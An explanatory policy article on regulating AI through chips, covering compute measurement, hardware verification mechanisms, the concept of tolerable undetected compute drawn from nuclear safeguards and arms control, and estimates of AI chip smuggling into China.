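# How much AI compute can go undetected before a chip rule fails

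## AI chips, compute and the rules that rest on them

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, the European Union puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and researchers have proposed treaties under which rival states would check one another's chips. All such rules let some violations through, so their designers must judge how much computing power can go undetected before a rule stops serving its purpose. The term for that amount, "tolerable undetected compute", is not yet standard.

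Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple arithmetic steps in parallel, which is most of what a neural network requires. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia. Google designs the TPU, and Huawei makes the Ascend line in China. Developers link thousands of accelerators together in data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as a typical scale for a frontier system, meaning one at or near the limit of current capabilities.

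### Why regulators look to chips

A seller or a government can withhold a chip because it is a physical object, whereas anyone who holds a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and send it around the world. The supply chain is also narrow. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for design, TSMC in Taiwan for fabrication, and ASML in the Netherlands as one of the few makers of chipmaking equipment. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule aimed at them leaves nearly all other electronics unaffected.

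Ansari (2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for chip rules in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and bases the case for such rules on three properties of compute. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict access to chips, and quantifiable because the number of arithmetic steps gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

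Chips are easiest to count at the factory. After that, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the final user. Ansari notes that export controls alone provide no way to verify where a chip went after the sale.

### Units and the chip-day

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The total is the rate multiplied by the time.

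An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it sustains 40% of that speed for the 86,400 seconds of a day, it delivers

10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day.

Both inputs are assumptions. The 10¹⁵ figure is the chip's approximate peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The 40% is utilisation, the share of that peak a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation varies between runs, and a chip's daily output varies in proportion, from 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 30% to 4.3 × 10¹⁹ at 50%. At 40%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size above which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 H100s working for 100 days.

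Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The most widely used counts come from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The choice of format makes no difference for chips whose speed also doubles, but for other chips the daily figure above is only approximate. Peak speed is also a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a finished model (inference), because that depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference in November 2026.

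In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock above 15 million H100e. The stock has grown quickly since. Shipments of Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. One percent of the January stock is 150,000 H100e, which by the conversion above would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days.

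### Three purposes for a chip rule

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and protect its own lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, enforces them. It checks exporters, the intermediaries they sell to and the foreign companies that end up with the chips, using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and site visits abroad. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has documented that restricted chips still reach China. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the goal is to detect and disrupt the large smuggling rings. Some leakage, meaning controlled compute that reaches a barred user, is therefore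 unavoidable. The controls fail when leakage gives China enough compute to cancel the delay they impose.

Domestic licensing covers companies within a government's jurisdiction, both the developers that train large models and the cloud providers that rent chips to them. A licence in the strict sense would require permission before a large training run begins, but existing law mostly requires less. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold and may estimate its compute from hardware use, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A single run above the threshold that the regulator never hears about can be enough for the rule to fail. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers'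 own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared runs.

Agreements between rival states to limit AI development are still only proposals. One that Ansari describes would follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a verification body that could inspect sites in every member state. The rival or an international agency would be inspecting a government, which has far more ways to hide things than a company. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that there may be no body that all sides would trust with a close view of their AI programmes. The agreement fails if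 one party can reach the forbidden result before the others notice and respond.

### Mechanisms in and around the chip

Inspectors and paperwork can do part of the checking. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would do more, using the chip or the equipment around it to report, prove or limit where and how someone uses the chip. Some of these mechanisms need new hardware, but O'Gara and colleagues explain that others need only a software update that uses existing security features.

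Location verification by signal delay uses landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known places. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, where a quick reply to a nearby server would show that the chip is not much further away. A slow reply is less conclusive, since a congested network also causes delay.

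Remote attestation lets a chip prove its identity and condition to a distant party. In Nvidia's version, software collects measurements of the chip's configuration, the chip signs them with a certificate based on its built-in keys, and a remote service compares them with reference values. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level code that controls it, but does not show what job the chip is running.

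On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs so that a verifier could calculate the size of a training run. One design that Ansari reviews places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. The H100 already has FLOP counters, but its engineers built them for debugging, and the chip's operator can access them through the firmware.

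A chip with an expiring licence depends on a cryptographic key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares such licences to product keys for commercial software. If renewal stops, the chip slows down or shuts off. In one design from the research organisation RAND, it falls to 1% of its normal performance. Stopping renewal could therefore make a smuggled chip unusable even if inspectors never found it.

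The guarantee processor is the most ambitious of the proposals. Petrie and Aarne would add a second processor, which outsiders could audit, to monitor the accelerator's work and check it against agreed rules. They would put the hardware inside a secure enclosure. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows traces of interference, sufficient for verifying past use. A credible promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, because otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

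### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari grades mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs), which engineers use to rank a technology from 1 (a bare concept) to 9 (a proven system).

- Currently deployable (TRL 7–9): the mechanism is already in use, or at least someone has built a version that works.
- Near-term (TRL 4–6): the basic science is settled, and engineers still have to turn it into a product.
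- Requires R&D (TRL 2–3): it looks possible on paper, but nobody has yet made one that works.
- Speculative (TRL 1): an idea that nobody yet knows how to put into practice.

The survey used the more cautious grade where the literature disagreed. Several mechanisms have more than one grade because their easy and secure versions differ in readiness.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
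| Location verification by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Remote attestation | Near-term on commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand a state with physical access |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Licences that expire | Requires R&D; remote disablement is politically speculative |
| Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure | Requires R&D |

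None of the five reaches the top grade. Most measures that do are administrative or external to the chip, including cloud providers' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls.

Commercial attestation has advanced since Ansari wrote in the survey that the security features of then-current GPUs did not support jobs spread over several chips. Intel (2026) lists both single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for Nvidia's H100 and B200. This is still far short of attesting a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

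Location checks are on the market, but in a weak form. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centres. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would work out a chip's approximate location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far. Because customers install the software themselves, it mainly lets honest owners show where their chips are. A smuggler can leave it off, and the authorities will notice the missing reports only if they know which chips should be reporting.

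The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips, set off a dispute over whether a stronger version is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is a better guide. It judged signal-delay checks feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and useful for generating leads, but found shortcomings that earlier discussion had neglected. In November 2026 the bill was still before Congress. Its text, as quoted in CAIS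 Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, says it cannot be read to require a kill switch, so the bill would produce location reports but would not shut off chips found in the wrong place.

The remaining mechanisms are years from wide use. CNAS noted in 2024 that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers had not designed them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close that gap. New chips then have to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build a guarantee processor into all leading designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stopped being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding parts to existing accelerators would shorten the wait. Firmware updates would shorten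 it most, but they would rely on the limited protection that those chips already have.

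## What tolerable undetected compute means

Even mature detection mechanisms will miss some chips. Tolerable undetected compute is the largest amount of compute that can escape detection while the rule still achieves its objective. Nuclear inspectors and arms-control negotiators have worked with similar quantities for decades. AI researchers have begun to apply the idea to chips but have not agreed on a formula.

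### The quantity and the assurance target

Let Q* be the smallest undetected amount of compute that defeats a rule's objective. Anything less is tolerable, because the rule still works even if nobody ever finds the violation. At Q* or above, the rule fails unless the verifier finds the violation in time. The verifier is whoever checks compliance, such as a regulator, an international inspector or a rival state. Its assurance target is to detect any violation of size Q* or more with probability at least 1 − β within time T. As a formula:

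P(detection within T | violation of size q) ≥ 1 − β, for every q ≥ Q*

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given".

- q is the size of the actual violation, which the verifier does not know in advance.
- β (beta) is the probability of missing the violation. If the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1.
- T is the time allowed, counted from the start of the violation. It must be short enough for the verifier to respond before the violator benefits.

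A claim of "90% detection" means little without the size of the clusters and the time taken to detect them. A verifier might find nine in ten hidden clusters of 50,000 chips but hardly any of 5,000, or it might find clusters only a month after the forbidden training run had finished.

The formula does not require the verifier to catch violations smaller than Q*. These violations are still illegal, and the verifier may catch many of them, but the rule does not depend on this. The damage from undetected compute tends to grow gradually, so Q* is usually not a sharp threshold. It is the amount at which the rule's designers judge that the rule no longer works.

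### Stocks, flows and totals

The unit of Q* depends on how the objective fails. Under an arms-control agreement, the danger is a hidden cluster that a state could use at any moment, so the natural measure is a stock, the number of hidden H100-equivalents. For export controls, a yearly flow is more useful because smugglers move chips in many shipments over many years. For licensing, Q* is a total in FLOP because licensing laws define a large training run by its total number of operations.

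Time links flow, stock and total operations. A flow of 10,000 H100e a year becomes a stock of 30,000 after three years if no chips fail. A stock of S chips running for d days at 40% utilisation delivers about S × d × 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so 1,000 H100e running for 290 days perform as many operations as 10,000 running for 29 days. A verifier that looked only for large clusters could miss the slower run.

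The designers must also decide which violations to add together. For export controls, Q* applies to all smuggling routes combined, because every smuggled chip adds to the same country's capacity. For licensing, Q* applies to each training run separately, because ten models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Measures that are easy to confuse with it

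The chance of detecting a single chip is a poor guide to the chance of detecting a violation. Suppose inspectors have a 0.1% chance of noticing any one illegal chip. If the chips are scattered and each detection is independent, the probability of finding at least one of q chips is 1 − 0.999^q. That is about 10% for 100 chips, about 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. But if all 10,000 are in one building, inspectors will find or miss them together, and the number of chips may make little difference.

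Coverage is the share of all relevant chips that the verifier knows about and monitors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware and ask how much the other 20% should worry a rival. They say this depends on the political reasons for the agreement. It also depends on the size of the fleet, since 20% of 5,000 chips is 1,000, while 20% of 5 million is 1 million.

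A chip's security determines how much work it takes to defeat its controls, while Q* sets how many chips must be defeated before it matters. If a technician needs a day to disable the controls on one chip, a team of 20 would need 250 days to alter 5,000 chips, which may be slow enough. That protection fails if the team finds a class break, a single flaw that defeats the controls on every chip of that design at once.

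A violation begins at the legal threshold, but the rule may not fail until violations are far larger. It is illegal to send even one restricted chip to a barred buyer, but one chip gives China no useful capability. A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that even if a verifier proved that a developer stayed below a limit on training operations, someone would still have to work out whether that limit addressed the danger.

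### The significant quantity in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot account for every gram, because every measurement of powders and liquids has some error. The agency therefore plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Its Safeguards Glossary gives these values:

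| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The values allow for material lost in processing, so the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

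The agency bases the time allowed on how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1–3 weeks for their oxides and other unirradiated compounds, 1–3 months for material in used reactor fuel, and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium or thorium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the resulting timeliness goals were one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation.

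IAEA inspectors commonly work to detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, which they call low, medium and high. To find how many items to check, they use the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items in the store and D is the number a cheat would have to empty or falsify to obtain the target amount. Take a store of 100 containers that each hold 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four of them to divert 8 kg, so D is 4. Inspectors need to check 44 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, but only 16 for a 50% chance. The real chance of detection is lower if the measuring method can mistake an emptied container for a full one.

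A state could also take the 8 kg a little at a time. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it in the accounts for a whole period. Abrupt diversion happens in one step, so detecting it requires checks during the year. Smugglers who moved 200 chips a week would move more than 10,000 in a year without sending a shipment large enough to stand out.

In the early 2000s the agency began to tailor its inspections to individual states, taking account of each state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation. It sets performance targets, and the example in its glossary is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The assurance target defined above is the same target with compute in place of nuclear material.

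In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities several-fold, because a skilled designer could build a low-yield bomb with a fraction of 8 kg of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The allowance for processing losses explains part of the difference, and a state building its first bomb would probably use more material than an expert. But if Cochran and Paine are right, a state could divert enough for a weapon while staying below the amount that inspectors plan to catch. Setting Q* too high in a chip rule would create the same problem, and a high detection probability would not correct it.

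### Adequate and effective verification

American arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with Soviet missiles and tried to solve it without numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes two rival standards. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration considered this too weak. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break some provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that appearing to allow this would hurt the United States politically. Their standard of "effective" verification therefore also covered smaller violations that might call for a political response.

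The best-known definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, a US negotiator of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. His test, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, was that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

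The Congressional Research Service found that Nitze's standard was similar in practice to the "adequate" standard it was supposed to replace, especially when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty. In 1988 Nitze told senators that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without Washington seeing some sign of it.

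The test has the same parts as the assurance target. Military significance corresponds to Q*, the time to respond corresponds to T, and high confidence corresponds to 1 − β. Nitze did not put a number on any of them, so officials could disagree about whether a particular violation was significant.

The answer also changed when the political situation changed American objectives, even though the warheads were as destructive as before. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited American and Russian warheads but had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it, and that the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's. A Russian violation would have given the United States no reason to build more weapons, so the Bush administration could in effect tolerate any number of undetected Russian warheads.

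AI researchers have adopted much of this reasoning. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for "early and reliable" warning, where "early" means before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. It does not say how much compute that would take. Baker and colleagues are more specific, limiting their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. As an illustration, 3,000 H100e running for 90 days would deliver about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

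### The argument for sizing assurance to Q*

The reasoning behind tolerable undetected compute has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Perfect detection is unattainable.
2. A rule's objective fails at some quantity of violation, which is usually larger than the first violation.
3. Analysts can estimate that quantity.
4. Verifiers should therefore size their assurance to it.

Few dispute that detection has limits. Harack and colleagues write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The INF Treaty came fairly close, but only after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of activity. For AI, Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade the detection methods that states can use without the other side's consent, such as building a data centre underground or placing one inside a power plant to mask its electricity use. A government that wants to prove its innocence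 can open every data centre it has declared and still not show that there are no others. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

Cold War analysts also thought in terms of quantities. Allan Krass, who studied the technology and politics of verification, argued that a state secretly breaking a treaty to gain an edge must commit a violation of substantial military significance and hide it until the new capability is ready to use. A handful of extra missiles would not have been enough. Export controls fit this pattern well. Licensing fits it less well, because one hidden training run may be enough to defeat its purpose. The relevant quantity is then the number of operations in that single run.

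When the parties value an agreement mainly as proof of good faith, any violation damages trust, however small, but only once someone finds it. Q* concerns violations that nobody has found, so the premise still holds while a small violation stays hidden.

Estimating Q* is the weakest part of the argument. In 1985 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked "what scale of evasion would be militarily significant?" and noted that officials argued about such questions within governments as well as between them. The IAEA's values have been disputed even though it can rely on the physics of nuclear explosions, and the link between compute and danger is looser than the link between nuclear material and weapons. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will greatly increase what developers can do with a given amount of compute, which would lower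 Q*.

Political assumptions can also distort an estimate. Thielmann (2010) recalls in *New START Verification* that Nitze belonged to "Team B", a group of outsiders whom President Ford invited in 1976 to reassess Soviet military power. Nitze warned that year of an "impending strategic imbalance" while, according to Thielmann, the United States was widening its lead in the number and accuracy of its warheads. The CIA's own estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and bomber range proved far better than Team B's. Nitze's test was sound, but its result still depended on who judged what was significant.

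A rough estimate can still be good enough. If analysts can only place Q* between 100,000 and a million chips, a system that reliably detects 50,000 is sufficient, and one that detects nothing smaller than 2 million is not. The estimate is too vague only when its range includes the smallest amount the system can reliably detect. In that case, the verifier should plan for the low end and revise the estimate as evidence comes in.

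The conclusion matters because accepting a tolerance can greatly reduce the number of chips inspectors must check, as the IAEA's sampling formula shows. Suppose a company has declared a million chips, and inspectors want a 90% chance of discovering that some are missing. If even one missing chip would be intolerable, they must check 900,000. If Q* is 10,000 missing chips, a random sample of 231 is enough, which cuts the work by a factor of nearly 4,000. The calculation assumes that an inspector can always tell whether a chip is present, and it applies only to declared chips, since nobody can take a random sample of a hidden stock.

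Detection is useful only if someone can act on it. A 2010 reply to critics of *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that enforcement is harder than verification, and that even perfect verification would leave the task of deterring or defeating a state that chose to break the rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts expected the United States not to respond to Soviet violations even if it found them, because it lacked the military means or the political will. A verifier in that position gains nothing from a smaller β. Q* therefore has to be a size at which a response would still work.

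### Objections and replies

A published tolerance could encourage cheats to take everything up to it. The IAEA publishes its significant quantities, but random sampling can still catch smaller diversions. The 231 checks in the example above would have a 21% chance of finding 1,000 missing chips, a tenth of the number they were designed to detect. If inspectors drew a new sample every month for a year, the chance would rise to about 94%. The IAEA also keeps its inspection plans for each state internal, so a government knows the quantity but cannot be sure how often or how closely inspectors will look.

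The reply is weaker for methods that miss anything below a certain size. Wasil and colleagues note that rough measurements of a data centre's energy use may reveal only large violations. A cheater who knew the limit of such a method could stay below it indefinitely. The verifier can publish its goal but keep the limits of its instruments secret, and it can aim to catch amounts well below Q*. It also needs that margin if several parties might cheat at once, because five hidden stocks each slightly below Q* add up to almost five times Q*.

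Others object that small violations reveal a government's intentions. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked the assumption that violations were "irrelevant" if they brought little advantage. It also argued that Soviet violations, such as the SS-25 missile, had often been militarily significant. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia supports the broader objection. It clearly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, although it would have been of little help in shooting down American missiles. The United States objected anyway, and Thielmann credits sustained diplomacy with getting the radar dismantled.

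That history is compatible with a tolerance, because a government can respond to every violation it finds while designing its inspections to guarantee only that it finds the large ones. But it has to be careful about what it treats as evidence of intent. If the records for a million chips are wrong by 0.1%, 1,000 chips will appear to be missing even though nobody has cheated. The IAEA faces the same problem and generally sets its tests to keep the chance of a false alarm small, for example 1%. A broken seal or a falsified record is much better evidence of bad faith than a small gap in the count.

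The last objection is that deterrence may not require high confidence. Under the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could make ten inspections a year at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. These inspections covered far too few missiles to verify the total, but the Congressional Research Service explains that random inspections at short notice had some chance of exposing extra warheads and so might deter a government from adding them.

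Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a cheat gains G if nobody detects the violation and loses L if somebody does. With a probability p of detection, cheating has a negative expected value when

p > G / (G + L).

If the loss from being caught would be four times the gain from cheating undetected, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter cheating. For minor violations, a verifier might reasonably accept a modest chance of catching cheating of any size.

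The same formula shows why this does not work for the most serious violations. A state that expected a decisive lead in AI might value it at nine times the likely penalty, so only a detection probability above 90% would deter it. The penalty is also uncertain. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that a violator must fear losing more from the victim's reaction than it gains from cheating, because the risk of discovery alone would not deter it. Iklé expected democracies to find it politically difficult to react. A verifier can rely on deterrence for small violations, but it still needs a high chance of detecting those that reach Q*.

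### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose someone secretly operates a cluster of 10,000 H100e, linked well enough for all the chips to work on one training run. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

| Size of training run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 290 days |

At 30% utilisation the run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 39 days, and at 50% it would take 23.

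For export controls, this cluster of 10,000 chips is negligible. It amounts to less than 0.07% of the world's stock in January 2026 and less than a tenth of the chips in a typical frontier system. Google's TPU shipments through Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 added as much capacity about every 11 hours. A rival that acquired 10,000 chips once would hardly shorten the delay that the controls impose. But if ten smuggling rings each delivered that many every year, the rival would gain 100,000 chips a year, which might not be negligible.

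Under a domestic licensing rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same cluster is a serious problem because its operator could cross the threshold in a month without telling the regulator. Wasil and colleagues put the training runs of the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly that size. A regulator that allowed itself 90 days to detect a violation might discover the cluster only after it had completed three such runs. If the licensing system was meant to supervise most large models, it could still do so, since other developers would still be complying. But it would already have failed if its aim was to stop anyone from training even one dangerous model in secret.

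A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would defeat a strict arms-control agreement. Suppose two rival states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and each counts on 30 days' warning before the other could complete one. The hidden cluster would pass the limit on the third day and reach slightly more than ten times the limit by the end of the 30 days. To get 30 days' warning, each state would have to be sure that the other was hiding fewer than about 1,000 H100e. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP instead, the 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete a banned run, and both states could tolerate them.

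## Export controls: how much leakage defeats the purpose

American export controls are meant to keep China's computing power well below that of the United States, rather than below a fixed number of chips. One million H100e would put China close behind a rival with two million, but far behind one with fifty million. The tolerable leakage is therefore a yearly rate or a share of China's total, and the number of smuggled chips alone does not show whether the controls are working.

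### The compute ratio

A simple ratio expresses the objective:

R = O / (L + D + S + C)

Every term is in H100e.

- O is the compute of the side that imposes the controls.
- L is the rival's legal imports.
- D is the rival's domestic production.
- S is leakage in the form of smuggled chips.
- C is compute that the rival rents from data centres in other countries.

Suppose the controls succeed as long as R stays at or above a target, R*. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of leakage beyond which they fail:

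Q* = O / R* − (L + D + C)

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has an estimate for every term in the denominator. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips from each source.

| Source of China's compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports (L) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production (D) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
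| Smuggled chips (S) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad (C) | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria compared this total of about 2.8 million H100e with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million for the whole world. That leaves about 17.2 million for everyone else, so R is about 6. The ratio between the United States alone and China is lower, because this calculation counts every other country's compute as American. Zakaria would be surprised if the total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, although a colleague who worked backwards from the compute required for Chinese AI models also arrived at about 2.8 million.

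With these medians, the tolerable leakage depends heavily on the target.

| Target ratio R* | Most compute China could have | Tolerable leakage Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 million H100e | 1.04 million H100e |
| 6 | 2.9 million | 470,000 |
| 7 | 2.5 million | 61,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 million | none |

The targets are illustrations, not US policy. Raising the target from 5 to 7 removes 94% of the tolerance for leakage, which is only what remains after counting the other three sources. At a target of 10, the controls would have failed even if no chips had been smuggled. The range for rented compute alone is 1.2 million H100e wide, more than any tolerance in the table, so even a government that had chosen a target could not yet calculate Q* with confidence.

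The same reasoning gives a yearly limit on leakage. Suppose one side adds 12 million H100e in a year and wants to keep a ratio of 6. Its rival can then add at most 2 million from all sources. If legal imports, domestic production and renting supply 1.7 million of that, the tolerable leakage is 300,000 H100e a year.

US law already contains one relative limit. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for licensed sales of certain chips to China. Under one condition, shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of that product's shipments to US customers. The cap applies only to legal sales, which have been small. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered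 mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025.

### How much has leaked

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of the compute inside China.

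A smuggled chip is diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China. Epoch AI calls these stages diversion and resale, and estimated the total separately at each one. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of results.

The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of the cases account for almost 90% of that compute. In one, US prosecutors say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The other is a gap of 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, in the records of a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account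 for undetected smuggling.

The estimate of diverted compute depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities detect between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a median of 25%. (A note to the same study gives the upper end as 60%.) The median draws on research into tax evasion, about 25% of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about 33% of which is detected. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The resulting median estimate of diverted compute is 530,000 H100e. With the other inputs unchanged, a detection rate of 10% would raise it to about 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% would lower it to about 170,000.

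Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

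The published figure is an average of the two, weighted toward diversion. Epoch AI explains that averaging the simulation results narrows the interval and raises the median. Some of the apparent precision therefore comes from the averaging. Five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence.

If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, everything else makes up two thirds, and

(1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.

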